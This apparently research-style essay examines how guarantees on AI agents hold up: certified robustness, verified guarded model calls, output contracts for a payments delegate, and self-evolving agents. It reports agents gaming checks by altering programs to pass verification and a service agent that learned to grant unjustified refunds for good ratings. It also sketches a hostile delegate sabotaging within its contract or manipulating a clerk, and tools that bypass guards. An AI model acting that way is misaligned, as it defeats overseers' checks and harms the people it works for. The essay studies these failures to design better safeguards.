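Suppose a 1-Lipschitz classifier gives a scan a score of 0.9 for "genuine" and 0.4 for "suspicious", a margin of 0.5. If the scan changes by a distance d, the pair of scores also moves by at most d. The margin shrinks fastest if one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, d/√2 each, which reduces it by d√2. To close a margin of 0.5, the scan must therefore change by at least 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, and at that point both scores would be 0.65. In general, the verdict cannot change within the radius

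r = margin / (L√2),

where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Distances here are Euclidean, meaning that one squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values. If these run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.35 allows one value to change by 0.35, or all of them by about 1.6/255 each.

The classifier already computes the scores, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. But a large margin is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose margin of 10.2 on one image vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

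The limit L = 1 holds for all weights, so any certificate the formula gives is true. But training can still produce weights for which the certified radius is too small to be useful. If the scores are 0.61 and 0.60, for example, the radius is only 0.007. Builders therefore use a loss that rewards large margins as well as correct answers.

Researchers measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certificate for a given radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare their own networks with earlier ones, including AOL, SLL and BRONet. These earlier networks had the following scores in percent, and on CIFAR-10 the largest radius was 108/255, or about 0.42:

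| Image set | Network | Accuracy without changes | Certified, smallest radius | Certified, largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL X-Large | 47.8 | 36.7 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 12.1 |

*LipNeXt* claims better results on nearly every measure, though AOL still leads at the largest radius on CIFAR-10. More training data can raise the scores. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (May 2025), Tobler, Syeda and Murray put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 78.1% for a radius of 0.141. But when Hu, Hu and Fredrikson enlarged their networks and trained them with extra images, certified accuracy fell while ordinary accuracy rose. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so the guarantee still comes with a large loss of accuracy, even on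 small pictures.

The method has a more basic problem with language models. Attention multiplies parts of the input with other parts, and such products have no fixed Lipschitz limit, just as the slope of x² keeps growing with x. Researchers have built modified attention layers that do have a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of image networks. They mention one certificate for text, with a radius measured in edits. It could guarantee that a classifier's output stays the same if somebody changes up to a certain number of characters.

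All these certificates guarantee that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier calls a forged invoice genuine with a margin of 0.5, the certificate ensures that it will also call every slightly altered copy genuine. A network that outputs 0.9 for "genuine" and 0.4 for "suspicious" for every input would be perfectly stable and would catch no forgeries. Certified accuracy does count correct answers, but only on test images whose correct answers are already known.

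### When the theorem holds and the program doesn't

Tobler and colleagues examined the reference software for GloRo, a method that trains networks to have a small Lipschitz constant and then uses an estimate of that constant to certify their robustness. They trained a network to read handwritten digits without trying to make it robust. Then they repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel, so the network computes practically the same function. But the tiny weights triggered a bug that made the software report far too small a Lipschitz constant. It rated 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly labelled and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within this radius that altered the label for 8,682 of the certified images.

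Two other errors allowed similar tricks. The software certified any output in which all scores were equal, although the margin is then zero. An attacker who knew the weights could search for an input that produced such an output, and the software would certify it for any radius. Rounding could also turn the computed constant into 0 for networks with very small weights. The program therefore didn't cover all the weights that the underlying theorem covers.

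The method's design was also flawed, because it estimated how far a matrix can stretch its input with a procedure that approaches the true value from below. If the procedure stops early, L comes out too small and the radius too large. Tobler and colleagues used a procedure that approaches from above instead. They wrote the whole certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the code never certifies an output it shouldn't, taking a few standard mathematical facts as axioms. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, but the network itself still runs in rounded arithmetic.

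The proof reduced the certifier's precision only slightly. On a digit network trained for robustness, the certifier passed 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo software. The larger limitation is that it handles only simple networks without convolutions. On CIFAR-10 it reached a certified accuracy of just under 36% at a radius of 0.141, less than half the best unverified figure.

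### Guarded calls to a language model

A language model can get a guarantee for all weights too, if the proof treats it as a box that may output anything. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, develop the output filter into a method for building whole agents this way. The user supplies a specification, and a language model, the planner, writes the agent's program in Dafny. The program may use other models, but only through guarded calls, which work as follows:

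1. The planner gives each call a contract. It may contain only conditions that a computer can evaluate for a particular input and output.
2. When the agent runs, the call requests an output from the model and checks it. If the output fails, the call passes the failed conditions back to the model and requests another, up to five outputs in the experiments. This is rejection sampling.
3. If every output fails, a fallback takes over. This is a simple program without any trained parts, and Dafny has already proved that it meets the contract.
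4. Dafny tries to prove that the agent's whole program meets the user's specification. It knows nothing about the result of a guarded call except the contract, so the proof covers all weights. If the proof fails, the planner revises the program.
5. Training then adjusts the weights freely to improve the agent's results. It also rewards outputs that pass the check, so that the agent needs the fallback less often.

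In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find a formula that fits noisy measurements. The user knows that the true value is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for larger x. One candidate was ax + b, where small networks supply a and b and guards keep both between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected it because a = b = 0 would give zero everywhere. Another candidate was a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Dafny verified this one because every a and d in these ranges satisfies both bounds. Training then produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

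The hardness results for transformers don't matter here because Dafny never looks inside the model. A trillion weights are no more difficult than ten.

### What the guarded agents achieved

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task. In the first, the agent adds annotations to a Dafny program so that the verifier can prove it correct, and the contract forbids any other change to the program. Without the contract, agents sometimes cheat by altering the program to make it easy to prove. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own made forbidden changes in 8.1% of its outputs on one test set and 10.3% on another.

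A second task consists of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, with rules about refunds and changes to bookings. Here the comparison was with Agent-C, a hand-built agent that checks each action against the rules before carrying it out. In a third task the agent turns word problems into mathematical formulas, and the comparison was with CRANE, which restricts the model to text that fits a grammar. All figures are percentages:

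| Task | Comparison system succeeds | SEVerA succeeds | Comparison system breaks contract | SEVerA uses fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations, HumanEvalDafny | 86.9 | 97.0 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Annotations, DafnyBench | 81.6 | 89.1 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Customer service, shop | 42.2 | 53.6 | 0.0 | 15.6 |
| Customer service, airline | 39.4 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| Word problems, GSM-Symbolic | 44.7 | 66.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

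SEVerA broke no contract on any task. On the remaining task, recovering formulas from data as in the example above, it found a provable formula in 33 of 35 cases. One established program, PySR, broke the known bounds in 63% of cases, and another, LLM-SR, in about a third. SEVerA's formulas fitted the test data better even in the cases where those programs respected the bounds.

SEVerA's zero violations are unsurprising because they follow from its proof. The tests also checked the same specifications that the guarded calls enforced, so they could not have revealed a mistake in a specification. Agent-C broke no rules in customer service either, because it too checked every action. SEVerA's contribution there was a higher success rate, but its lead in the airline test amounts to about five conversations out of at most 40.

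The contracts also seem to have improved performance. When Banerjee and colleagues ran the same search without them, the airline agent succeeded in 44.7% of conversations and broke the rules in 25.5%. They argue that the contracts rule out shortcuts early, which directs the search towards better programs. The fallback explains little of the gain, since SEVerA kept most of its lead when they left out the cases that used it.

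Only the word-problem experiment tested the claim about fine-tuning on a language model. Training raised the success rate from 53.2% to 66.0%, again without a violation. Training for customer service would have cost too much, and the weights of the model used for the annotations were not public. The claim rests on the proof, so I don't think the narrow test is a serious weakness.

### What must already be right

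The guarantee depends on several things that SEVerA assumes are correct. The user supplies the checkers, such as the program that compares an annotated file with the original or the one that applies the refund rules. Earlier tools that compared files as plain text missed some of the cheating, and a guarded call using such a tool would have approved it. The user also supplies contracts for library functions and axioms about them, which Dafny accepts without proof. Dafny and the translator that turns the verified program into Python must also be sound.

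An axiom can easily contain a mistake. One axiom in the formula example states that if x ≤ 1, a larger exponent never gives a larger power. This is true between 0 and 1 but false for x = −2, because (−2)² is 4 and (−2)¹ is −2. The error does no harm in the example, which takes powers only of positive numbers, and a separate rule may exclude negative ones. But a verifier that accepts a false axiom may prove false statements.

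### Fifty payments of €1,000

Suppose the office gives its delegate a guarded call whose only contract is that no payment may exceed €1,000. The delegate could still lose the office €50,000 by sending fifty payments of €1,000 to the same account. The checker would have worked and the proof would still be valid for all weights, because the contract doesn't limit the total.

The office can fix this by keeping a running total and holding each day's payments under €20,000. That contract is just as easy to guarantee, and it stops the twentieth payment. Monitors that check whole sequences of actions can enforce more complicated rules of this kind. But somebody had to foresee the fifty payments, or learn about them by losing the money once. The daily limit still allows nearly €400,000 to go out in a month with twenty working days, so the office may want a monthly limit as well. The contract against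 altered programs also came after the problem was known, since Banerjee had already reported this kind of cheating in an earlier paper with different co-authors.

### Two delegates, one contract

A guarantee that a delegate keeps its contracts does not show that the delegate is on the office's side. The guarantee holds for all weights, so if some weights produce a loyal delegate and others a hostile one, it covers both, and the office cannot use it to determine which one it has.

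Suppose thirty valid invoices of €1,000 each are waiting, and the daily limit allows nineteen payments. The contract permits all of the roughly 55 million ways to choose which nineteen to pay. A loyal delegate pays the invoices that are about to incur late fees, while a hostile one pays the others and lets the fees build up. A hostile delegate can also propose only forbidden payments, so that the fallback sends every invoice to the clerk and the office falls behind. If the contract covers payments but not emails, it can also send the clerk a convincing request to approve a new supplier.

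The office could add more contracts, which works well for some tasks. Each contract removes some options, and if every remaining option were acceptable, the delegate's goal would no longer matter. For example, an agent that annotates programs may have any goal, but if the program is unchanged and the verifier accepts the annotations, the user has what they asked for. Annotations are hard to find but easy to check, so a contract can cover nearly everything the user cares about.

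Contracts also limit the damage from bad actions they can't rule out. The daily limit keeps a hostile delegate's payments below €20,000 before somebody reviews them at the end of the day. Without it, the whole account is at risk. An office that can tolerate the worst outcome its contracts allow doesn't need to know the delegate's goal. This seems to me the best argument for output contracts, and it is probably sufficient for narrow jobs where little can go wrong.

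The reply is weaker for tasks where checking the result takes the same judgement as producing it. The office could require the delegate to pay the exact amount of the order, on the due date, to the account it names. A hostile goal couldn't affect such a payment, but a ten-line program could do the same job. The office wanted a delegate for the cases that such rules don't settle, such as the former supplier's plausible invoice for work it never did. A contract can stop that payment by requiring a signed confirmation that the work was done, but somebody in the office then has to find out whether it was before signing.

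## What happens to a guarantee when the delegate goes on learning?

If the delegate keeps learning after the office has accepted it, the running system soon differs from the one a verifier's proof covers. A single lesson can also make it break the contract.

Suppose the two-weight payment model starts with the weights (0, 1), so it always proposes the amount of the order. It then provably satisfies the contract, which caps payments at €1,000 when neither the invoice nor the order exceeds that amount. An invoice for €3,000 arrives against an order for €1,000, and a clerk approves it in full because somebody had extended the order by telephone. The model learns from this decision with a step size of 0.01. With amounts in thousands of euros, the gradient of the squared error is 2 · (1 − 3) · (3, 1) = (−12, −4), so the new weights are (0.12, 1.04). For the next routine invoice, €1,000 against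 an order for €1,000, the model proposes €1,160. The contract no longer holds, even though the clerk was right and the step reduced the squared error on the clerk's example from 4 to 2.56.

A clip at €1,000 would still work, since it holds whatever the weights are. But a delegate can also learn without changing its weights.

### Weights, memory, tools and workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent that learns on the job into four parts, any of which can change after a task. Its weights change if it trains on its own experience, and its memory changes when it writes notes about what worked. It can also write or download new tools, which are programs it calls, and rearrange its workflow, the sequence of model calls that turns a request into an action. A payments delegate might train on the clerks' decisions, note that a certain supplier always rounds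 up, write a script for reading scanned invoices, or add a second model call that checks the first.

The weights of deployed language models mostly stay fixed (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*), so an office is likely to encounter the other three routes first. In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) calls a learning loop "non-parametric" if it changes only the memory, the tools or the interface.

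A network with frozen weights always computes the same function, but its input is the invoice plus whatever notes the delegate retrieves for it, and the notes change. If we count the memory as part of the system, then after the first new note the running system is no longer the one the proof covers. If we count it as part of the environment, the proof has to hold for every note the memory might ever contain. A guarded call meets that requirement because it assumes nothing about what the model outputs, but a verifier's proof about a small box of inputs does not cover every possible note.

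New tools and workflows can bypass even a guarded call. If the delegate writes a script that sends instructions straight to the bank, the guard still checks every payment it receives, but some payments no longer reach it. The office therefore has to keep the bank password where only the guard can use it.

### What happened to agents that taught themselves

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for learning that makes an agent harmful without anybody intending it, and they looked for it along all four routes. For the weights, they studied Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents programming tasks and trains on its own attempts to solve them. They trained the model for 200 steps and tested it on harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses gradually fell, although the invented tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share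 from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level before Absolute-Zero training.

SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trains on exercises chosen to address its recent failures. Before this training, it avoided phishing sites and refused to put a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. Afterwards, it edited the video and no longer avoided the sites. It also became less safe in most risk categories on a benchmark for such agents.

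SE-Agent, a different system despite the name, keeps its weights fixed and writes down strategies from past programming tasks. Shao and colleagues let it work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and then asked it for malicious code. For the workflow route they used AFlow, which searches for better arrangements of model calls, and ran it for 20 rounds on harmless programming exercises. In both cases they also tried a short warning in the prompt as a remedy. All figures are percentages of the requests for malicious code:

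| Route | Response | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refuses | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Succeeds | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refuses | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Succeeds | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The best workflow that AFlow found has no obviously unsafe step. It generates three answers independently and then selects one, and the selection step tended to prefer the more detailed answer. If each attempt refuses with a probability of 0.363 and the selection step takes any answer over a refusal, the whole system refuses only when all three attempts do, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. That is close to the observed 5.6%, though the three attempts are probably not fully independent, so the match may be partly luck. The refusal rate could therefore fall without the underlying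 model becoming any less safe, because selecting the best of three answers doesn't preserve refusals, just as running two modules in sequence didn't preserve the daily payment limit.

The evidence on tools includes no comparison with an earlier state, so it measures a risk rather than a change. Agents built a tool for a harmless task, then faced a similar task that contained a security trap. On average, eight leading models acted unsafely in 65.5% of these cases. In one example, an agent wrote a tool that removes names and telephone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool worked as built, but the remaining ages and postal codes could still identify patients.

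Most of these results concern refusals, which are only loosely connected to goals. An agent may refuse less often because it cares less about harm, because it has become more eager to finish tasks, or because a habit from safety training has faded. A payments delegate that has learned to favour one supplier could still refuse every request for malicious code.

### The refund that earned a good rating

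One experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer to goals. They wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and the feedback they received. In one case the history favoured reassurance, and the agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. With such histories in their prompts, seven leading models acted against the interests of the user or the employer in 71.8% of cases on average. Without the histories, no model did so in any case. Telling the models in the prompt to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the average to 51.4%.

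The histories were artificial, but the same thing happened when a simulated service agent built up its own memory over 100 conversations. Its behaviour on ten test questions was stable at first, and an office that tested it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, but its behaviour collapsed at round 60. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned from this that refunds earn high ratings.

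This looks more like a change of goal than losing a refusal does, because the agent had begun to pursue ratings at the company's expense. But its weights hadn't changed, and the faulty lesson was in a memory that people can read and edit. If the agent had learned it through training, the lesson would have been somewhere in the weights, where nobody knows how to look for it.

### Harmless experience can also do damage

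An office's delegate may become less safe as it learns, even if it only ever handles honest invoices. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven language models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents collected notes from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. In the first set of tests, the agents' memory stayed fixed after the harmless tasks. All seven models carried out more harmful requests with the notes than without them on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

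A longer prompt can by itself make a language model less reliable. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out when they added notes continuously:

| Model | Without notes | With notes | With padding of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
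| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The padding had little effect, so the content of the notes must account for most of the increase. Notes from completed tasks describe how to do things but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe, and safety kept declining in runs of over 800 steps. Notes about refusals counteracted this, but they also made the agents refuse too much and so do worse on harmless tasks.

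Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which an agent switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. On the household benchmark, between 18% and 39% of the switches, depending on the model, happened because the notes helped the agent produce correctly formatted output. These agents had previously failed at the harmful task because they lacked the skill, so part of the measured drop in safety came from improved competence.

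### When narrow training changes everything else

Training a model's weights on one topic can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned in areas unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. Risky financial data can have the same effect, which matters for anyone planning to train a payments delegate on past decisions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on such data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

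The same experiment also included a repair that pushed the network's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. One version of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and another raised it to 74.6%, both well above the original model's score. Yet 24.2% and 20.8% of the answers, respectively, were still misaligned. A delegate could therefore do better on an honesty test than the model the office first approved and still be much worse in other respects.

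Researchers disagree about why training can make a model misaligned. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some believe that training strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, while others point to the intent implied by the training data or to properties of the training process. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides good evidence for the persona account. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity. Removing all activity along these directions during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding such activity to the original model made it misaligned without any training.

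If this is right, a model can pass every test and still be a few training steps away from broad misbehaviour, because the disposition is already there. But the change may be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

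Other work from 2026 gives reasons for caution about the phenomenon itself. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it, and at first a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately. This apparent quick recovery depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites a finding that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or when the threshold changes.

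Answers to open questions are probably better evidence of a model's goals than refusals are, but they are still outputs that somebody has to judge. As long as the verdict on an answer depends on who judges it, "is not misaligned" can't serve as a specification.

### Can the office simply prove it again?

If learning invalidates a proof, the office could run the verifier again after every update. Incremental verification is meant to reduce the computation this takes by reusing work from the earlier proof. For example, a verifier that splits the problem into cases can keep the list of splits that succeeded and try them first on the updated network.

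A related method, proof sharing, reuses work between different questions about the same network. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, describe how it works:

1. The verifier proves that an image keeps its label under certain changes. In doing so it computes a range for every neuron in, say, the second layer.
2. It widens these ranges as far as it can while still proving that the remaining layers give the right label. It stores the result as a template.
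3. For the next question, it computes the ranges only up to the second layer.
4. If they all lie inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Otherwise it has to continue as usual.

In a network with seven layers, a template after the second layer saves at most five sevenths of the work per question. If 80% of the questions match and looking them up takes no time, the verifier does 1 − 0.8 · 5/7 = 43% of the original work and runs 2.3 times as fast.

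Step 2 also indicates how much of the proof stays valid when the weights change. The template depends only on the layers after it, so it remains valid if learning changes only the first two layers. If learning changes only the last layers, the verifier can keep the ranges for the earlier ones and redo the rest. But ordinary training changes weights in every layer, so neither half of the old proof is valid as it stands. Das and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where most edits affect a small part of the code. Even there, the seL4 team found that re-verifying a small change can take a lot of work.

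Das and colleagues kept the network fixed in all their experiments and changed only the question, which is the easier case. The networks had between 1,400 and 8,448 neurons and classified handwritten digits or small photographs. An established method that uses templates at fixed layers nearly doubled the speed of verification on some networks but slowed it by up to 14% on others. Their own method first samples 200 questions to decide whether templates are worthwhile. It was 1.13 times as fast as the established method on average, and at best 2.1 times as fast as verification without templates.

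The main obstacle is that a template has to be wide enough to contain the ranges from many different questions. As it widens, more neurons can be either above or below zero, so the verifier can no longer determine what ReLU will do to them, and its bounds become too loose for a proof. This is less of a problem for networks trained with verification in mind. No question matched a template on the photograph classifier with ordinary training, which is also how most language models are trained.

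Verification is fast enough for networks this small, even without templates. The verifier got through 750,000 questions in two and a half hours or less, though on some networks it could prove only a minority of them. An office could run it every night on a small classifier that sorts scanned invoices. The built-in Lipschitz limit takes even less computation, since it still holds after every update. No first proof exists for the language model at the centre of the delegate, so there is no earlier work to reuse.

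Repeating a proof also doesn't ensure that the changed model will pass. The verifier would have found that the payment model with weights (0.12, 1.04) breaks its contract, but this helps only if the office runs the verifier before the new weights take effect. Running such a check on every proposed change is called an update gate.

### Freezing the delegate and restoring a stored copy

The office could also stop the learning by freezing the delegate's weights, storing a copy of the whole system on the day it passes its checks, and restoring that copy every night. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss this kind of measure in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which is about how long an institution that relies on AI systems could keep the same goals.

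Resetting the system every night to the version that passed the checks works very well against drift. The office can confirm that the restored copy matches the original bit for bit, so each morning it runs the same system it checked. If the system is equally likely to learn something harmful at any time between resets, the harmful lesson lasts for half the interval on average, or twelve hours with nightly resets. The service agent that learned to give refunds would have lost the effect of the high rating overnight.

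The reset has to cover everything the delegate has written that can influence it later. A new entry in the list of approved suppliers, a script in a shared folder or an email to a clerk can survive a nightly reset. Chen and colleagues observe that an attack needs only one successful path, while recovery has to deal with every place the influence might return from. They found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts adapting again.

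A reset also brings back any faults the delegate had when it was copied. If training produced a delegate that tries to empty its queue of invoices instead of paying what the office owes, each nightly reset restores that goal. Freezing therefore preserves an existing goal guarantee, or an output contract that a verifier proved for the frozen weights, but it can't provide either.

The drawback is that the delegate cannot adapt. Clerks have to correct the same mistake every day, and a fraudster who finds one forged invoice that works can send a similar one after every reset, because the delegate has no memory of the first. Suppliers, prices and tax rules also change, so the delegate's environment gradually becomes less like the one in which the office tested it. Clerks can record some of this knowledge in an ordinary database, but not the skill of recognizing a new kind of fraud. Fixed controllers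 have the same weakness, which is why engineers developed adaptive control, in which controllers adjust themselves as they run.

Many offices would probably compromise by letting a copy of the delegate learn separately and replace the running version only after it passes a check. Shao and colleagues recommend something similar in a checklist that they have not tested as a whole. It requires a permanent log of all changes, stored versions known to be safe, a rehearsed way of returning to them, safety tests before any update goes live, and human review whenever the agent tries to modify its fundamental goals. An office can enforce the last requirement if the goals are written in a file. If they are in the weights, any training step might modify them, and the reviewer would have no way to tell which one did.

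## Has any engineering field kept a guarantee while the system adapts?

Adaptive control, which uses self-adjusting controllers, has kept guarantees during adaptation for a limited class of systems. Engineers first pursued it because an autopilot with fixed settings works well only over a small range of speeds and altitudes, and fast aircraft leave that range on ordinary flights.

The MIT rule, an early learning rule from 1958, used gradient descent on the control error. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021), engineers soon found that it could make a system unstable, especially if there was a delay between measuring the error and adjusting the settings. They replaced it with rules designed to allow a stability proof. Since then, engineers in the field have mostly put stability first, learning the correct settings second and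 optimal performance last.

### A proof that includes the learning

Suppose a chemical reaction gives off heat and runs faster when it is warmer. Let x be the number of degrees by which the reactor exceeds its target temperature, x′ the change in x per minute, and u the effect of heating or cooling. A simple model is

x′ = ax + u,

where a is a positive number that nobody has measured. If a = 1 and nobody intervenes, a deviation of one degree grows to about twenty in three minutes. The controller cools in proportion to the deviation, so u = −kx. Any gain k above a would make the deviation die out, but the engineers don't know a. They therefore let the controller adjust k by the rule

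k′ = g·x²,

where the positive constant g sets the speed of learning. The gain rises as long as the reactor is off target.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises while the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Pick any positive number m, let k* = a + m, and define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g).

1. The rate of change of V is V′ = x·x′ + (k − k*)·k′/g.
2. Inserting the equations for x′ and k′ gives (a − k)x² + (k − a − m)x².
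3. The terms with a and k cancel, which leaves V′ = −m·x².
4. V never rises and cannot become negative, so x and k stay within fixed limits. The total of x² over all time also cannot exceed the starting value of V divided by m. Since x changes at a limited rate, it could not keep returning to some distance from zero without exceeding that total. It therefore goes to zero.

This works for every a, and the engineers don't need to know k* or m, which appear only in the proof. *Adaptive and non-adaptive control without identification*, a survey by Ilchmann and Ryan (2006), reports that the same rule stabilizes a class of larger linear systems.

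Unlike the clip on payments, which holds for all weights, this guarantee depends on the learning rule adjusting the gain k. The proof includes the gain as part of the system and the learning rule as one of its equations, so it still applies to the running system while k changes. Freezing the gain too early would break the guarantee. If it were frozen at k = 0, for example, the reactor would overheat.

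The proof covers the temperature but not what the controller has learned. If a = g = 1 and the gain starts at zero, the gain settles at 2.41 after an initial deviation of one degree and at 4.16 after one of three degrees. Both gains control the reactor, but the value of a can't be read from either. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the temperature stays close to its target on the way. With a = 10 instead, an initial deviation of one degree would grow to about ten degrees before it shrank.

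### A little extra heat

Now suppose a nearby pipe, which the model leaves out, heats the reactor at a constant rate d. Once k is well above a, the deviation stays near d/(k − a), or about d/k when k is large. It never reaches zero, so k keeps rising. The learning rule becomes roughly k′ = g·d²/k², which gives k³ ≈ 3g·d²·t, so the gain grows without limit, roughly as the cube root of time. If a, g and d are all 1, the gain is about 15 after a thousand minutes and 145 after a million.

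In the model this does no harm, and the deviation shrinks. But real valves and thermometers lag slightly. If each has a lag of six seconds, a standard stability test shows that the loop becomes unstable once k exceeds 16.2, because corrections then arrive so late that they enlarge the temperature swings. The gain passes this limit after about 20 hours. The swings increase x², which makes k rise faster, and the rule cannot lower it. An operator watching only the temperature would have seen it move steadily closer to the target, to within 0.07 degrees, shortly before the reactor went out of control.

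Engineers call this parameter drift. Ilchmann and Ryan warn that even slight measurement noise can drive the gain up without limit. They also cite a proof that the rule tolerates disturbances whose total energy is small enough, but a constant disturbance adds energy for as long as it lasts.

### The Rohrs counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had stability proofs for a much wider range of adaptive controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues examined the assumptions behind these proofs in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). One was that engineers know the system's relative degree, roughly the number of smoothing stages between the control and the measured output. The reactor model has a relative degree of one, but the valve and the thermometer raise it to three. Every physical system has such extra dynamics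 at high frequencies, and Rohrs and colleagues thought it futile to try to model them all.

Rohrs and colleagues traced the instability to a step that all these controllers share. The learning rule multiplies the error by a signal from the system and adds up the products over time to adjust a controller setting. If the error and the signal swing at the same frequency, the products may not average to zero. For example, if the error is 0.1·sin(t) and the signal is sin(t), their product is never negative and averages 0.05. With t in seconds, the setting moves by an average of 0.05 per second, or 180 in an hour, although the error never exceeds 0.1. The swing can come from an outside disturbance, or from the operator's commands at a frequency where the machine doesn't match its model. They concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence in practical designs.

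Rohrs and colleagues did mention a possible remedy, which is to vary the commands enough that the controller keeps learning the right values. Engineers call this persistent excitation, meaning that the inputs vary enough to determine every unknown parameter. The two-weight payment model lacked it because invoices and orders always agreed in the training data, and a single mismatched invoice would have supplied it. In a control loop, however, varying the inputs disturbs the machine that the controller is meant to keep steady. Rohrs and colleagues also warned that the variation has to be mainly at low frequencies, and that the safety margin may still be extremely small.

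### Three repairs and what they give up

Other repairs change the learning rule. A dead zone stops the learning while the deviation is small. Leakage makes the gain decay slowly, and projection keeps it within a fixed range. In the reactor with the extra heat and both lags, again with a = g = d = 1, they have these effects:

| Repair | Learning rule | Final gain | Final deviation in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
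| None | k′ = x² | rises without limit | unstable after about 20 hours |
| Dead zone | k′ = the part of the deviation above 0.1 | 11 | 0.1 |
| Leakage | k′ = x² − 0.01k | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| Projection | k′ = x², but k stops at 12 | 12 | 0.09 |

With a dead zone, the guarantee is only that the temperature approaches to within 0.1 degrees of the target. The engineers also need to know how large the disturbance can get. If the pipe gave off twice as much heat, the gain would rise to 21 before the learning stopped, exceeding the limit of 16.2. Ilchmann and Ryan report that a controller with a dead zone has regulated the acidity of a real biogas reactor.

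*Asymptotic Dynamics in Adaptive Gain Control* describes leakage as a response to the same unlimited growth of the gain. But leakage also makes the controller gradually lose a gain that works. Without the pipe, the original rule would bring the reactor exactly to its target, but with leakage the gain falls until the temperature settles 0.1 degrees away. In *Two scale high gain adaptive control*, Polderman and Mareels (2002) criticize the existing repairs in general for this drawback and propose a more complicated rule to avoid it.

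*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps simple adaptive systems bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics, and calculates the permitted range for the Rohrs counterexample. But engineers have to know a safe range in advance. In the reactor, they can rely on a cap of 12 only if they know that a is not much above 2. If a is 5 or more, the two lags make the reactor unstable at every constant gain. The original proof covered every a only because the model left out the valve and the thermometer.

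### The X-15 accident

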